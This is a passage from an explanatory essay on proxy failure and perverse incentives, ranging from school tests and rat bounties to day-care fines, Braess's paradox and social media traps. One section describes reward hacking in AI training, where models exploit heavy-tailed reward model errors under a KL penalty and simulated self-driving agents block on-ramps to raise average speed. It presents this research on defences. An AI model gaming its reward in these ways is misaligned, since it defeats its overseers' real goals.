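Another remedy is to use several proxies and require good results on all of them, which Neth notes is an existing technique in machine learning. It helps most when the proxies make different mistakes. Suppose the ministry ranks 1,000 schools, half of them poor, and one in fifty of the poor ones again gets a freak bonus big enough to beat every good school. With one test, a poor school is practically certain to come top. If the ministry uses two tests with independent errors and ranks schools by the lower score, a poor school needs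 the bonus on both tests to come top. The chance that at least one of the 500 gets it on both is about 18%, and the equivalent chance with three tests is about 0.4%.

However, if the extra points come from drilling past papers, a school that drills will probably do well on all three tests, so the extra tests will add little protection. More measures also don't help with a feature that none of them covers, because together they form a proxy that still leaves it out. Neth therefore thinks that reporting several indicators alongside gross domestic product may improve policy without fully solving the problem.

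### Staying close to a trusted starting point

The drift penalty in language model training is meant to keep a model near the kind of answers its reward model scores reliably. It relies on the same trade-off as Goldilocks' law, between a high score and closeness to default behaviour. How well it protects depends on how it measures drift, and the usual measure, KL divergence, has a loophole.

Kwa and colleagues show that a model can exploit heavy-tailed errors by behaving exactly as before nearly all the time and very occasionally giving an answer with a hugely inflated score. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x^2.5, and the model's average score must rise by at least 10 points. If it gives answers with errors above 1,000 one time in 100, its KL divergence from the original model is about 0.12 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million one time in 100,000, the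 divergence is about 0.0002 nats. Making the errors rarer and larger can bring the divergence as close to zero as desired, while the answers are on average no more useful than before. If the errors had an exponential distribution, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

Kwa and colleagues searched for such answers in a real reward model. The best one they found was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and add less than 0.03 to the average score. This suggests that the model could not be exploited this way, though they could not search every possible answer. They also point out that training may not find policies that exploit such answers even where they exist. Capping the score would rule these policies out, but a cap can create new errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to pursue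 enormous gains or avoid enormous losses.

The penalty isn't sufficient when the tails are light, either. Kwa and colleagues think the declines Gao and colleagues measured probably came from errors that depend on the true value. They conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training on human approval has worked as well as it has.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty. They say that reward hacking has occurred only when optimising a proxy leaves the true reward below that of a starting policy, such as ordinary human driving. This is the "worse than before" comparison. They also require the proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward under the starting policy, because otherwise it would never have been a reasonable proxy. They then prove that

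true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. For each thing the new policy does, we divide how often the new policy does it by how often the starting policy did. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, minus one.

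If a measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, its scores are normally distributed, and someone keeps only the top fifth of the options, each of those options comes up five times as often as before, so χ² is 4. The measure rises by 1.4 standard deviations and the square-root term is 1.2, so the goal must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If only the top tenth are kept, the measure rises by about 1.75 but the square-root term is 1.8, so the goal is no longer guaranteed to rise. For the top 1%, the formula allows a loss of about 4 standard deviations, though it doesn't predict one.

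Chi-squared (χ²) divergence penalises very unusual behaviour far more heavily than KL divergence does. In the power-law example, giving answers with errors above 1,000 one time in 100 produces a χ² of about 3,200. Switching to rarer and larger errors, which reduced the KL divergence almost to zero, raises χ² to about 100,000.

The usual penalty applies only to the actions an agent chooses in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues also apply it to the situations the agent reaches. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the actions but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

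They tested these penalties in five settings. The numbers are median true rewards, in thousands for traffic and glucose, and higher is better:

| Setting | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
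| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, all five agents ended up worse than the starting policy. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues took most of their settings from earlier work on reward hacking, so the column doesn't show how common such losses are. The chatbot's "true" reward is again only a larger reward model.

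The chi-squared penalty beat the usual one in every setting. But the table gives the result for the best of several penalty strengths, judged by the true reward, which a real designer couldn't see. The theory recommends a strength, but calculating it requires r. Estimating r means judging the true value of a sample of ordinary behaviour, which is much easier than measuring every feature at every step, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule requires.

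The theorem can rule out a loss but doesn't guarantee an improvement, and staying close to the starting policy also limits how much an agent can improve. In the pandemic simulation, an agent trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65, so the agent trained with the penalty missed most of the possible gain.

### When people come to care about the proxy

All these remedies need someone who still cares about the true value and can judge it at least roughly, for example by telling whether the schools are getting worse or how closely the test scores track education. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people can lose this ability. A relative of his went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their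 daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided to put step counts first.

Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, happens when simplified versions of a person's rich and subtle values come to dominate their practical reasoning. These simplified versions, usually numbers, come from a social setting the person has entered. His examples include citation rates, school rankings and grade point averages. He thinks people are vulnerable because a clear number has an advantage over a vague ideal, both in private thought and when they have to justify themselves to others.

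Normally, experience helps people correct their idea of what they want. Someone who walks a lot and feels miserable may conclude that health involves more than walking. Nguyen argues that value capture prevents this correction, because people stop adjusting their values in light of their own experience. This is a serious problem for chill optimisation, which relies on people sensing that things are getting worse. The two friends might not have noticed a problem with their holiday, because it was going very well by their step counts.

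Calling the friends' holiday a loss means judging it by their earlier values. If they now care about steps more than opera, one could object that steps are part of what they truly value and that they lost nothing. Using their earlier values still seems fair if Nguyen's guess is right, because they never weighed opera against steps and found it less important. But the change in their values also means that they may be the last to notice the loss. In the story, the relative noticed it because she still wanted to go to the opera.

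## When do incentives produce more of what they were meant to reduce?

The two friends who skipped the opera had come to care about their step counts, but people will also pursue a number they don't care about if someone pays them to. They will look for the easiest way to earn the money, which may not be what the payer intended. A bounty on pests can make pests worth breeding, a bonus for one task can draw effort away from another, and a fine can look like a fair price for doing the wrong thing.

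### Paying for one task out of two

Economic models of pay used to have trouble explaining why so many contracts specify a fixed wage even when a good measure of output exists. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) suggested in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that most jobs involve several tasks, only some of which employers can measure. One of their examples was a dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents said teachers would teach the basic skills on the test instead of encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

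Suppose a teacher spends some hours a day on drill, which the test measures, and others on curiosity, which nothing measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest model makes three assumptions, which in her case are:

- An hour of drill is exactly as tiring as an hour spent on curiosity, so only her total hours matter to her.
- She is happy to work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage, and needs extra pay only to go beyond that.
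- Drill is worthless to pupils who get nothing else.

To put made-up numbers on this, let h be her total hours, and let

value to pupils = 10 × √(hours on drill × hours on curiosity)

cost to the teacher = ½ × (h − 8)²

Under a flat wage she works 8 hours, where the cost is zero. She doesn't mind how she divides them, so she spends 4 on each task, as the school asks. The pupils get 10 × √16 = 40, which is also the total value.

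Now the school adds a bonus of 2 for each hour of drill. An hour on curiosity is just as tiring and earns nothing extra, so she drops it. She adds hours of drill until the marginal cost, h − 8 per hour, equals the bonus of 2, which happens at 10 hours. The pupils get 10 × √(10 × 0) = 0 and the teacher bears a cost of 2. Drill has risen from 4 hours to 10, but total value has fallen from 40 to −2. The total excludes the bonus because it only moves money from the school to the teacher.

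Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that under these assumptions the best bonus is zero, even if the measure has no error. Penalising drill would not help either, because she would then stop doing it.

The collapse is so complete because the teacher is indifferent between the two tasks. A bonus of a penny an hour would be enough to end all the lessons in curiosity, which is hard to believe of a real teacher. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for tasks that compete less directly. If we ignore errors in measurement, it comes to

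best bonus = D − (K × s)

where D is the value of an extra hour of drill, K is the value of an extra hour on curiosity, and s is how many hours of curiosity she gives up for each extra hour of drill. Let D be 3 and K be 5. If s is 0.4, the best bonus is 1, well below the 3 that drill is worth. If s is 0.8, the formula gives −1, and a positive bonus leaves total value lower than a flat wage would. The two tasks may also help each other. If each extra hour of drill led her to spend 0.2 hours more on curiosity, the best bonus would be 4.

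The baseline here is a flat wage, so the harm from incentives depends heavily on how well people work for one. A teacher who did nothing without a bonus would have no lessons in curiosity to give up when one was offered. The theorem on omitted features has the same limit.

Some of the evidence for the model comes from building contracts. Commercial contracts often reward finishing on time, but home renovation contracts seldom do, even though delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that commercial buyers can reward speed without losing quality because they can specify and check it. This suggests that homeowners and builders avoid incentives they expect to backfire, but it doesn't measure any damage from such incentives. As a remedy, the model suggests putting the measurable tasks into one job with strong incentives and the others into another job with a fixed wage.

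### The rat bounty in Hanoi

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) recount how French officials in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, began to pay rat catchers for every dead rat in 1902. Deliveries grew rapidly, yet the number of rats underground seemed not to change. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials instead offered the whole population one cent per tail. Thousands of tails came in, but then people noticed rats without tails running about the city. Some catchers had apparently cut off the tails and let the rats go, perhaps so that they would breed, and other residents had set up rat farms.

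The story comes from the historian Michael Vann, who described his search through archives in France and Vietnam to Marc Jason Gilbert in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018). Vann points out that the records support this story about rats but not the famous tale from Delhi, in which British officials pay for dead cobras, people breed cobras for the money, and the breeders release their snakes when the payments stop. The Delhi tale gave economists the name "cobra effect", but it is apocryphal.

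John and colleagues write that Hanoi's rat population surged when the bounty ended, because people released rats that had become worthless, but they give no counts to show whether the city ended up with more rats than before. While the bounty lasted, a breeder with 100 caged rats would have taken the city's money without changing the number of rats in the sewers. If he released them when it ended, the city would have had 100 more. Catchers who let tailless rats go did less good than honest catchers would have done, but those rats were already in the city. So the scheme mostly wasted money while it ran, and if it left the city worse off than before, that happened when officials ended it. This complicates the advice to stop as soon as a proxy fails, since stopping here may have done more damage than anything before it.

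### Making a gas in order to destroy it

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* puts its warming effect at 12,000 times that of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, factories that destroyed the gas could earn carbon credits and sell them to buyers elsewhere, who could then emit more. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in another gas, so destroying a tonne of HFC-23 could earn about 12,000 credits.

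Destroying the waste gas cost factories less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. At the peak price, a factory could make a profit of roughly €276,000 on each tonne of gas it destroyed. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) notes that the credits could bring in more than it cost to make the refrigerant, the factories' main product, which could make it worthwhile to produce the refrigerant mainly for its waste gas.

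Selling carbon credits for destroying a waste gas can raise total emissions if a factory makes extra gas to destroy, even though it releases none of the extra gas. Suppose a factory has been venting gas equivalent to 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It starts destroying the gas and sells 100 credits, which let the buyers emit 100 tonnes more than they otherwise could. Total emissions stay the same, though the world has met its limits more cheaply. If the factory then raises its output of the gas to 150 tonnes, destroys all of it and sells 150 credits, its own emissions are still only 100 tonnes lower than before the scheme, but the buyers emit 150 tonnes more. Total emissions are then 50 tonnes higher than if the scheme had never existed.

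Factories did respond in this way. One part of the treaty, the clean development mechanism (CDM), gave credits for projects in developing countries. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that refrigerant plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. A second part, Joint Implementation, covered Russia. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) studied every Russian project under that scheme that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another powerful greenhouse gas. All of them raised their waste gas output to unprecedented levels once extra waste could earn credits.

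The comparison is with each plant's own past, and two details make it more convincing. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that the three projects had safeguards in their documents but removed them in 2011, the year output jumped. According to Physics Today, production of the main chemical did not rise to match in at least two plants, so stronger demand for it can't explain the extra waste. Kollmuss nevertheless told The Daily Star in *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* that the researchers could not prove fraud.

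The size of the damage is much less certain than its direction. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (2015), Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin estimated that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits probably didn't represent additional cuts. Using these credits may have made global emissions about 600 million tonnes higher than if countries had made the cuts at home. But this estimate covers every kind of project, including those credited for cuts that would have happened anyway, and we can't tell how much of the increase came from plants that made waste on purpose.

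However, the CDM may not have increased emissions overall. Some refrigerant plants raised their output between 2001 and 2004, the years used to set their baselines, and later earned too many credits as a result. But a study from the research institute RFF, reported by Carbon Pulse, found that other plants earned too few, and that the two errors may have cancelled out. If so, the CDM's 19 HFC-23 projects mostly wasted money, paying up to €24 for what cost less than €1, and left the climate about where it would have been without them. The Russian projects are harder to excuse because nothing similar is known to have offset their extra credits.

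### A fine for late parents

In 1998 ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, took part in an experiment on fines. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. Gneezy and Rustichini (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000) counted late pick-ups for four weeks. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. After twelve weeks the centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

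The averages, worked out from their data for each centre, are as follows:

| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups rose by 8.4 a week at the centres that introduced a fine and fell by about 0.8 at the others, so the fine seems to have caused about nine extra late pick-ups a week at each centre. Ten centres is a small sample, but late pick-ups rose by at least 70% at all six that introduced the fine.

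In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated their experiment on fining parents who collected their children late, using ten centres and records for each family. Lateness again rose when the fine began, and it rose further when the fine ended. Families who had often been late before the fine increased their lateness most. Gneezy and Rustichini also arranged for the economist Ariel Rubinstein to telephone the managers and ask about the study.

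The fine may have increased lateness by showing parents how little they risked. Their contract gave the closing time but not the consequences of lateness, so they may have feared that the day-care centre would eventually expel their child. Once the fine was introduced, parents could infer that 10 shekels was the worst they had to expect. They would still know this after the fine was removed, which would explain why lateness stayed high.

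The other explanation is that parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they ought not to abuse, and once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked. This easily explains the rise, but it explains why removing the fine didn't restore the old restraint only if people keep treating something as a commodity once it has been for sale. A related experiment by the same economists gives this explanation some support. Subjects promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than subjects promised nothing for their answers. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they couldn't tell from their data which explanation was right.

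Punctuality ended up worse than before and worse than it would have been without the fine. This did not necessarily leave everyone together worse off. Parents who paid 10 shekels for some extra time presumably thought it worth the money, and the owners kept the fines. The teachers were worse off because they stayed late more often without extra pay. After the fine ended, the owners lost that income, and parents still came late.

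The result also depends on the fine being small. Gneezy and Rustichini agree that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They mention that many American centres charge much more and seem to have few late parents, though they hadn't studied the American figures.

### Surgeons who choose their patients

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Such "report cards" should help patients find good surgeons and give bad ones a reason to improve. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because otherwise surgeons who took the hardest cases would look the worst.

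But no adjustment can include everything a surgeon notices. Imagine 100 patients whose records look alike, of whom 20 are frailer than the records show. If 10% of the frail patients and 2% of the others die after surgery, a surgeon who operates on all of them has a death rate of 3.6%. If he turns away 10 frail patients and takes 10 sturdier ones instead, the rate drops to 2.8%, although he operates no better than before. Suppose that 15% of frail patients die without surgery and that the 10 extra sturdy patients gain nothing from surgery. Then his choice lowers his published death rate but raises the expected number of deaths among all 110 patients by half a death.

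Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for this effect in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly Americans insured by Medicare, the federal health programme. Earlier studies had counted only patients who had surgery, but surgeons can choose whom they operate on. Dranove and colleagues therefore followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, about 1.77 million people, whether or not they had surgery. To estimate what would have happened without report cards, they compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states over the same years.

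The measure of how ill patients were was what hospitals had spent on them in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and hardly changed among those in other states. Among heart attack patients, it rose by similar amounts in both groups of states. So bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania was going to healthier patients, even though people in those states had not become healthier overall.

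Bypass surgery became more common after the report cards, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13.1%, and the whole increase went to healthier patients. Sicker patients, those hospitalised in the year before their heart attack, got no more bypass surgery and less of the main alternative, widening the artery with a balloon. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 points on a base of 9.4%, and their repeat heart attacks by about half a point on a base of 5.5%. Their death rate within a year rose by 0.8 points under one way of dating the report cards, but showed no clear change under the other. Healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Hospital spending rose about 4% overall, though this increase was no longer statistically significant when the comparison was only with neighbouring states.

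Dranove and colleagues estimate that the report cards left sicker patients in worse health than if there had been no report cards. Patients as a whole also did somewhat worse on heart failure, but the evidence on deaths is weak.

Two earlier studies of New York, by Hannan and colleagues (1994) and by Peterson and colleagues (1998), had concluded that report cards greatly improved care. Dranove and colleagues reproduced the main finding behind this conclusion. Among patients who had bypass surgery, the share who died within a year had fallen by about one percentage point, which they attribute to healthier patients rather than better surgery. In an earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons had admitted to accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

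Dranove and colleagues have the better comparison, because a study that counts only patients who had surgery leaves out the people surgeons turned away. But their evidence has limits too. Heart attack patients made up only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients, and only two states had report cards of this kind. Something else could have changed in those states at the same time, though the main health results held up when a separate time trend was added for them. The records also cover at most four years, and Dranove and colleagues accept that the long-run benefits might be large.

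Some of the promised benefits appeared even in the short run. Teaching hospitals, which are probably better at difficult cases, took a growing share of the sickest patients. A later review of the evidence, Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), concludes that report cards improve quality, and lead surgeons to select patients strategically, only when the cards are public. Keeping the scores private would thus stop surgeons from avoiding sick patients, but it would also remove the pressure to improve.

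### Does every proxy fail in this way?

John and colleagues use the Hanoi rats to introduce their claim that proxy failure is an inherent risk in any system that pursues a goal. They describe a "regulator" that has a goal and rewards or selects "agents" according to a proxy. In Hanoi the regulator was the colonial government and the agents were the people who brought in tails. But a regulator doesn't have to be conscious or even have a mind. Peahens select mates by their displays, which are a proxy for the quality of the offspring. In the brain, on this account, a burst of dopamine is a proxy for something worth learning, and addictive drugs produce the burst when there is nothing worth learning.

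The argument has three steps. A system with a goal usually needs a proxy to pursue it. Rewarding the proxy creates pressure for the proxy and the goal to diverge, because some ways of raising the proxy do nothing for the goal. They then diverge unless something else in the system prevents it.

John and colleagues use "failure" to mean only that the proxy and the goal diverge. A test that becomes slightly less informative and a bounty that leaves a city with more rats both count as failures. Their claim could therefore be true everywhere without anyone ending up worse off than before. The third step also makes the claim hard to test. If a proxy keeps working for decades, one can always suppose that something is preventing the divergence, so the claim rules out very little until somebody can measure the two pressures separately.

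The strongest reply came from commentators in the same journal, who pointed to heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to make decisions. These also rely on proxies, but feedback doesn't make them fail. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle at which she sees it stays steady. The angle is a proxy for being in the right place, and it keeps working however often she uses it, because nobody gains by making it look right when she is in the wrong place. The commentators suggest that successful heuristics survive because the regulator and the agents want the same thing. If they are right, a proxy fails in this way only when it is used to reward people whose interests differ from the regulator's, though it could still omit something or contain errors when their interests agree.

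Other commentators argued that some of the examples from biology aren't failures, and that much depends on how hard a signal is to produce. Production costs matter in the human cases too. The Russian plants made extra gas because making and destroying it cost less than the credits were worth. In Hanoi, a rat farm was profitable only if raising a rat cost less than one cent. Wild rats also get harder to catch as they become scarce, while farmed rats cost no more to raise. A bounty can therefore pay mostly for hunting at first and mostly for farming later, even if the amount and the people collecting it stay the same.

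## How can everyone pursue their own values and all end up worse off?

In Hanoi, people could profit from the bounty because a rat's tail was a poor proxy for a dead rat. But a group can also produce a result that all its members dislike without anyone relying on a flawed measure. Each person may know exactly what they value and pursue it sensibly, yet make it harder for the others to get what they value. If everyone does this, they can all end up worse off than if they had cooperated, which economists call a coordination failure.

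### Two towns and the same teachers

Suppose two neighbouring towns, Eastham and Westham, both have education worth 60 on the scale used earlier. Either town can run a recruitment campaign to attract good teachers from the other. A campaign uses up money that would have bought 10 points of education. If only one town campaigns, it gains teachers worth 20 points and the other town loses them. If both campaign, as many teachers move one way as the other. The table gives the result for Eastham first and then for Westham:

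| | Westham doesn't campaign | Westham campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Eastham doesn't campaign | 60, 60 | 40, 70 |
| Eastham campaigns | 70, 40 | 50, 50 |

If Westham doesn't campaign, a campaign raises Eastham from 60 to 70. If Westham does, a campaign raises Eastham from 40 to 50. So Eastham does better by campaigning either way. The same is true of Westham, so both campaign and end up at 50. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can improve its result by changing only its own decision.

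This situation is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both go free sooner if both keep quiet than if both inform.

Both towns measured education perfectly. The people involved didn't have to be selfish, since each council may care only about its own town's children. Two charities, one for whales and one for rainforests, could likewise spend their money luring away each other's donors.

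The table doesn't show whether the towns end up worse off than before. If they have always campaigned, 50 is their normal level, and they are missing 10 points they could have had. But suppose a county office used to assign the teachers and then let the towns compete for them. That change would lower both towns from 60 to 50.

### A new road that makes every journey longer

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess found that a new road can slow down everyone who uses a road network. In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide, and each takes 45 minutes however many people use it.

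Half the drivers take each route, because otherwise some would switch to the quicker one. With 2,000 drivers on each narrow road, everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

The council now opens a link road from A to B, which costs nothing to use and takes no time. A driver can go from Start to A, cross to B and drive on to End, using both narrow roads and neither wide one. The first driver to try this gets there in 40 minutes. Others follow, and the narrow roads fill up. If equal numbers leave each of the old routes, the times change like this:

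| Drivers using the link | Minutes by the link | Minutes by the old routes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 (for the first to try it) | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

The link is the quicker choice in every row, so drivers keep switching until all 4,000 use it and everyone takes 80 minutes. HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* points out that a single driver who went back to an old route would take 85 minutes, because she would still share a narrow road with everyone else.

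The new link has therefore made every driver's trip 15 minutes longer, even though all the old roads are still there. No one gains anything that might make up for this. An extra option can't harm someone choosing alone, because she can ignore it, but a driver who ignores the link is still delayed by the other 3,999 people who use it.

The damage depends on how busy the roads are. With 2,000 drivers instead of 4,000, the same link would cut everyone's journey from 55 minutes to 40. It starts to do harm above 3,000 drivers. A council could therefore build a useful road that became harmful as the town grew, even if drivers kept choosing their routes in the same way.

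The link has some value even with 4,000 drivers. If only 500 used it, the average trip would take slightly less than 65 minutes, which is the lowest average possible. But the other 3,500 would each have a reason to join them.

Mathematicians have proved that when the travel time on every road rises in a straight line with traffic, as it does here, drivers who choose their own routes can make the total travel time at most a third longer than the best possible. In this example it is about 24% longer. With other kinds of congestion there is no such limit. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) applies the same kind of reasoning to data travelling through the internet.

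Cases from real cities suggest that Braess's paradox may occur outside the example. Traffic around Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway, and congestion in part of Manhattan eased when 42nd Street closed for Earth Day in 1990. But the example keeps the number of drivers fixed, whereas some people stop making the journey when a real road closes, and having fewer cars would speed up traffic even without the paradox.

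### Contests over rank

Only ten universities can be in the top ten. If one spends more and climbs a place, it pushes another down. If they all spend more, the order may stay the same. In a contest over rank, all the competitors can therefore spend more money or effort without any of them moving up.

How much of a prize do the contestants spend trying to win it? Suppose two firms want a contract worth 100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of what they both spend on lobbying. If one spends x and the other y, the first can expect

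100 × x/(x + y) − x

When each firm spends the amount that is best for it given what the other spends, both spend 25. Each has a 50% chance of winning the contract, the same as if they had drawn lots, but is 25 worse off. With ten firms, each spends 9 for a 10% chance, which is worth 10, so together they spend 90 competing for 100.

The firms still gain slightly, because somebody has offered them a contract. An arms race may have no such prize. The podcast Clearer Thinking gives arms races as the classic example of this kind of trap. It explains that countries spend a growing share of their income on weapons because each expects its enemies to do the same, which leaves less for their citizens. If two rivals each raise military spending from 2% of national income to 4%, neither gains an advantage, and each has 2% of its national income less to spend on everything else. Both are then worse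 off than before, provided weapons are valued only for the advantage they give.

Competing efforts don't always cancel out. More weapons may make war less likely, or may make it far more destructive if it comes. They also let a country threaten deliberate harm, which can lead to a bad result in a different way. And some contests benefit people outside them. Two petrol stations that keep undercutting each other are in a prisoner's dilemma, since both would earn more if neither did, but their customers get cheaper petrol. If the owners agreed to stop, most people would call it a cartel. So whether competition has made "everyone" worse off depends on who is included.

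### Must competitors give up everything else?

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, collects many traps of this kind, including arms races, cancer, and governments that cut taxes to lure businesses from each other. Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, stands for incentives that lead competitors to sacrifice what they love, although none of them wants the overall result.

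One of Alexander's examples is fish farming in a shared lake. Suppose 100 farms each earn 1,000 a month in clean water, and each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by 10, including its own. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs 300 a month to run. If all the farms run their filters, each makes 700. A farmer who turns his filter off saves 300 and loses only 10 from his own waste, so he makes 990 while the others drop to 690. Each of the others can also gain 290 by turning his filter off, however many have already done so, but if they all do, every farm makes nothing.

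Alexander makes a much broader claim, that when people compete for something, one of them will discover how to get more of it by giving up some other value. Those who make the same sacrifice prosper, while those who refuse fall behind and eventually disappear. Soon all the survivors have made the sacrifice, so their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but they have all lost the value. Then someone discovers another sacrifice, and Alexander argues that this continues until competitors have given up everything that doesn't help them compete.

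Alexander's argument resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that an optimiser pushes to the minimum every feature that the proxy omits. Here the proxy is competitive success. The argument also has a similar weakness. The theorem requires every feature to use up resources, and the argument requires every other value to be a handicap in competition. Honesty often isn't a handicap, because customers return to a shop that doesn't cheat them. Rested workers may also bake better bread.

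When a value really is a handicap, its survival depends on how tight the competition is. Suppose a bakery takes in 100,000 a year. Its necessary costs are 85,000, and it spends another 5,000 on giving its staff longer breaks, which leaves a profit of 10,000. A rival abolishes breaks and cuts its prices by 5%. The bakery can match the cut, keep the breaks and still make 5,000. But if earlier price wars had reduced its income to 90,000, it would have no profit, and matching the cut would lose it 4,500 a year. The owner would then have to end the breaks or eventually close.

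Alexander gives four reasons why competitors haven't yet sacrificed everything. They may have surplus resources, like the bakery with a healthy profit. There are physical limits to what people can give up, since workers can't keep working without sleep. Competitors may also be competing to provide things that people want. Finally, people can coordinate. He doubts the first three will last as technology improves, and puts his hopes in coordination.

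His claim is therefore hard to test. Critics of the essay point out that most people alive today are better off than their ancestors, after centuries of fierce competition in trade. This is strong evidence against the idea that competition normally makes life worse, but weaker evidence against Alexander's forecast, which is about a time when the surplus has gone. The traps he collects also give the forecast little support, since they can't show how often competitors avoid such traps or whether the surplus will ever run out.

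He considers authoritarian rule as a remedy, but concludes that a society under it would probably lose to foreign rivals without the same restraint. He hopes instead for something he calls a Gardener, which would optimise for human values and be powerful enough to end the competition. But whoever built it would have to specify those values, and would face all the problems of pursuing a fixed goal with great power.

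### Apps that people use and would pay to lose

Some of the best evidence of a trap in ordinary life concerns social media. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. It defines a product market trap as a product that someone chooses to use when others do, but would rather nobody used.

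The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. A computer would then draw an offer, and a student would receive it only if it was higher than the price she had named, so she had no reason to name a false price. On average, users wanted $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. Earlier studies had found similar amounts, and the usual interpretation is that users value the platforms highly.

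The researchers then described a much larger study, in which all participating students at a university might leave together. If the others would also be offered money to leave, the average amount students wanted for leaving fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram, since a platform is less useful when fewer friends are on it. Finally, the students chose between keeping things as they were and having every participant leave, themselves included. On average, TikTok users would have paid $24 for everyone to leave, and Instagram users $6.

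These answers make it possible to compare three situations, with the value of everyone leaving set to zero:

| Over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| All participants leave | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone stays | −$24 | −$6 |
| The student leaves and the others stay | −$79 | −$53 |

The last row comes from subtracting the $55 or $47 that users wanted for leaving on their own. Staying is much better than being the only one to leave, so people stay, even though the average user would prefer that nobody was there.

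The averages hide a lot of disagreement. Among TikTok users, 60% would have paid for everyone to leave, compared with 46% of Instagram users. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same team, reports that 83% of participants who didn't use TikTok would also have paid to remove it, so the harm wasn't limited to users. (The figure for Instagram was 56%, but the experiment included only 25 people who didn't use it.) The brief also reports that fear of missing out was the main reason for staying among 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users who wished everyone would leave.

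To test whether the students simply disliked phones or large technology companies, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which people use without caring much whether their friends do. Students wanted to keep the map apps even when the choice covered everyone, and only 5% preferred a world without them.

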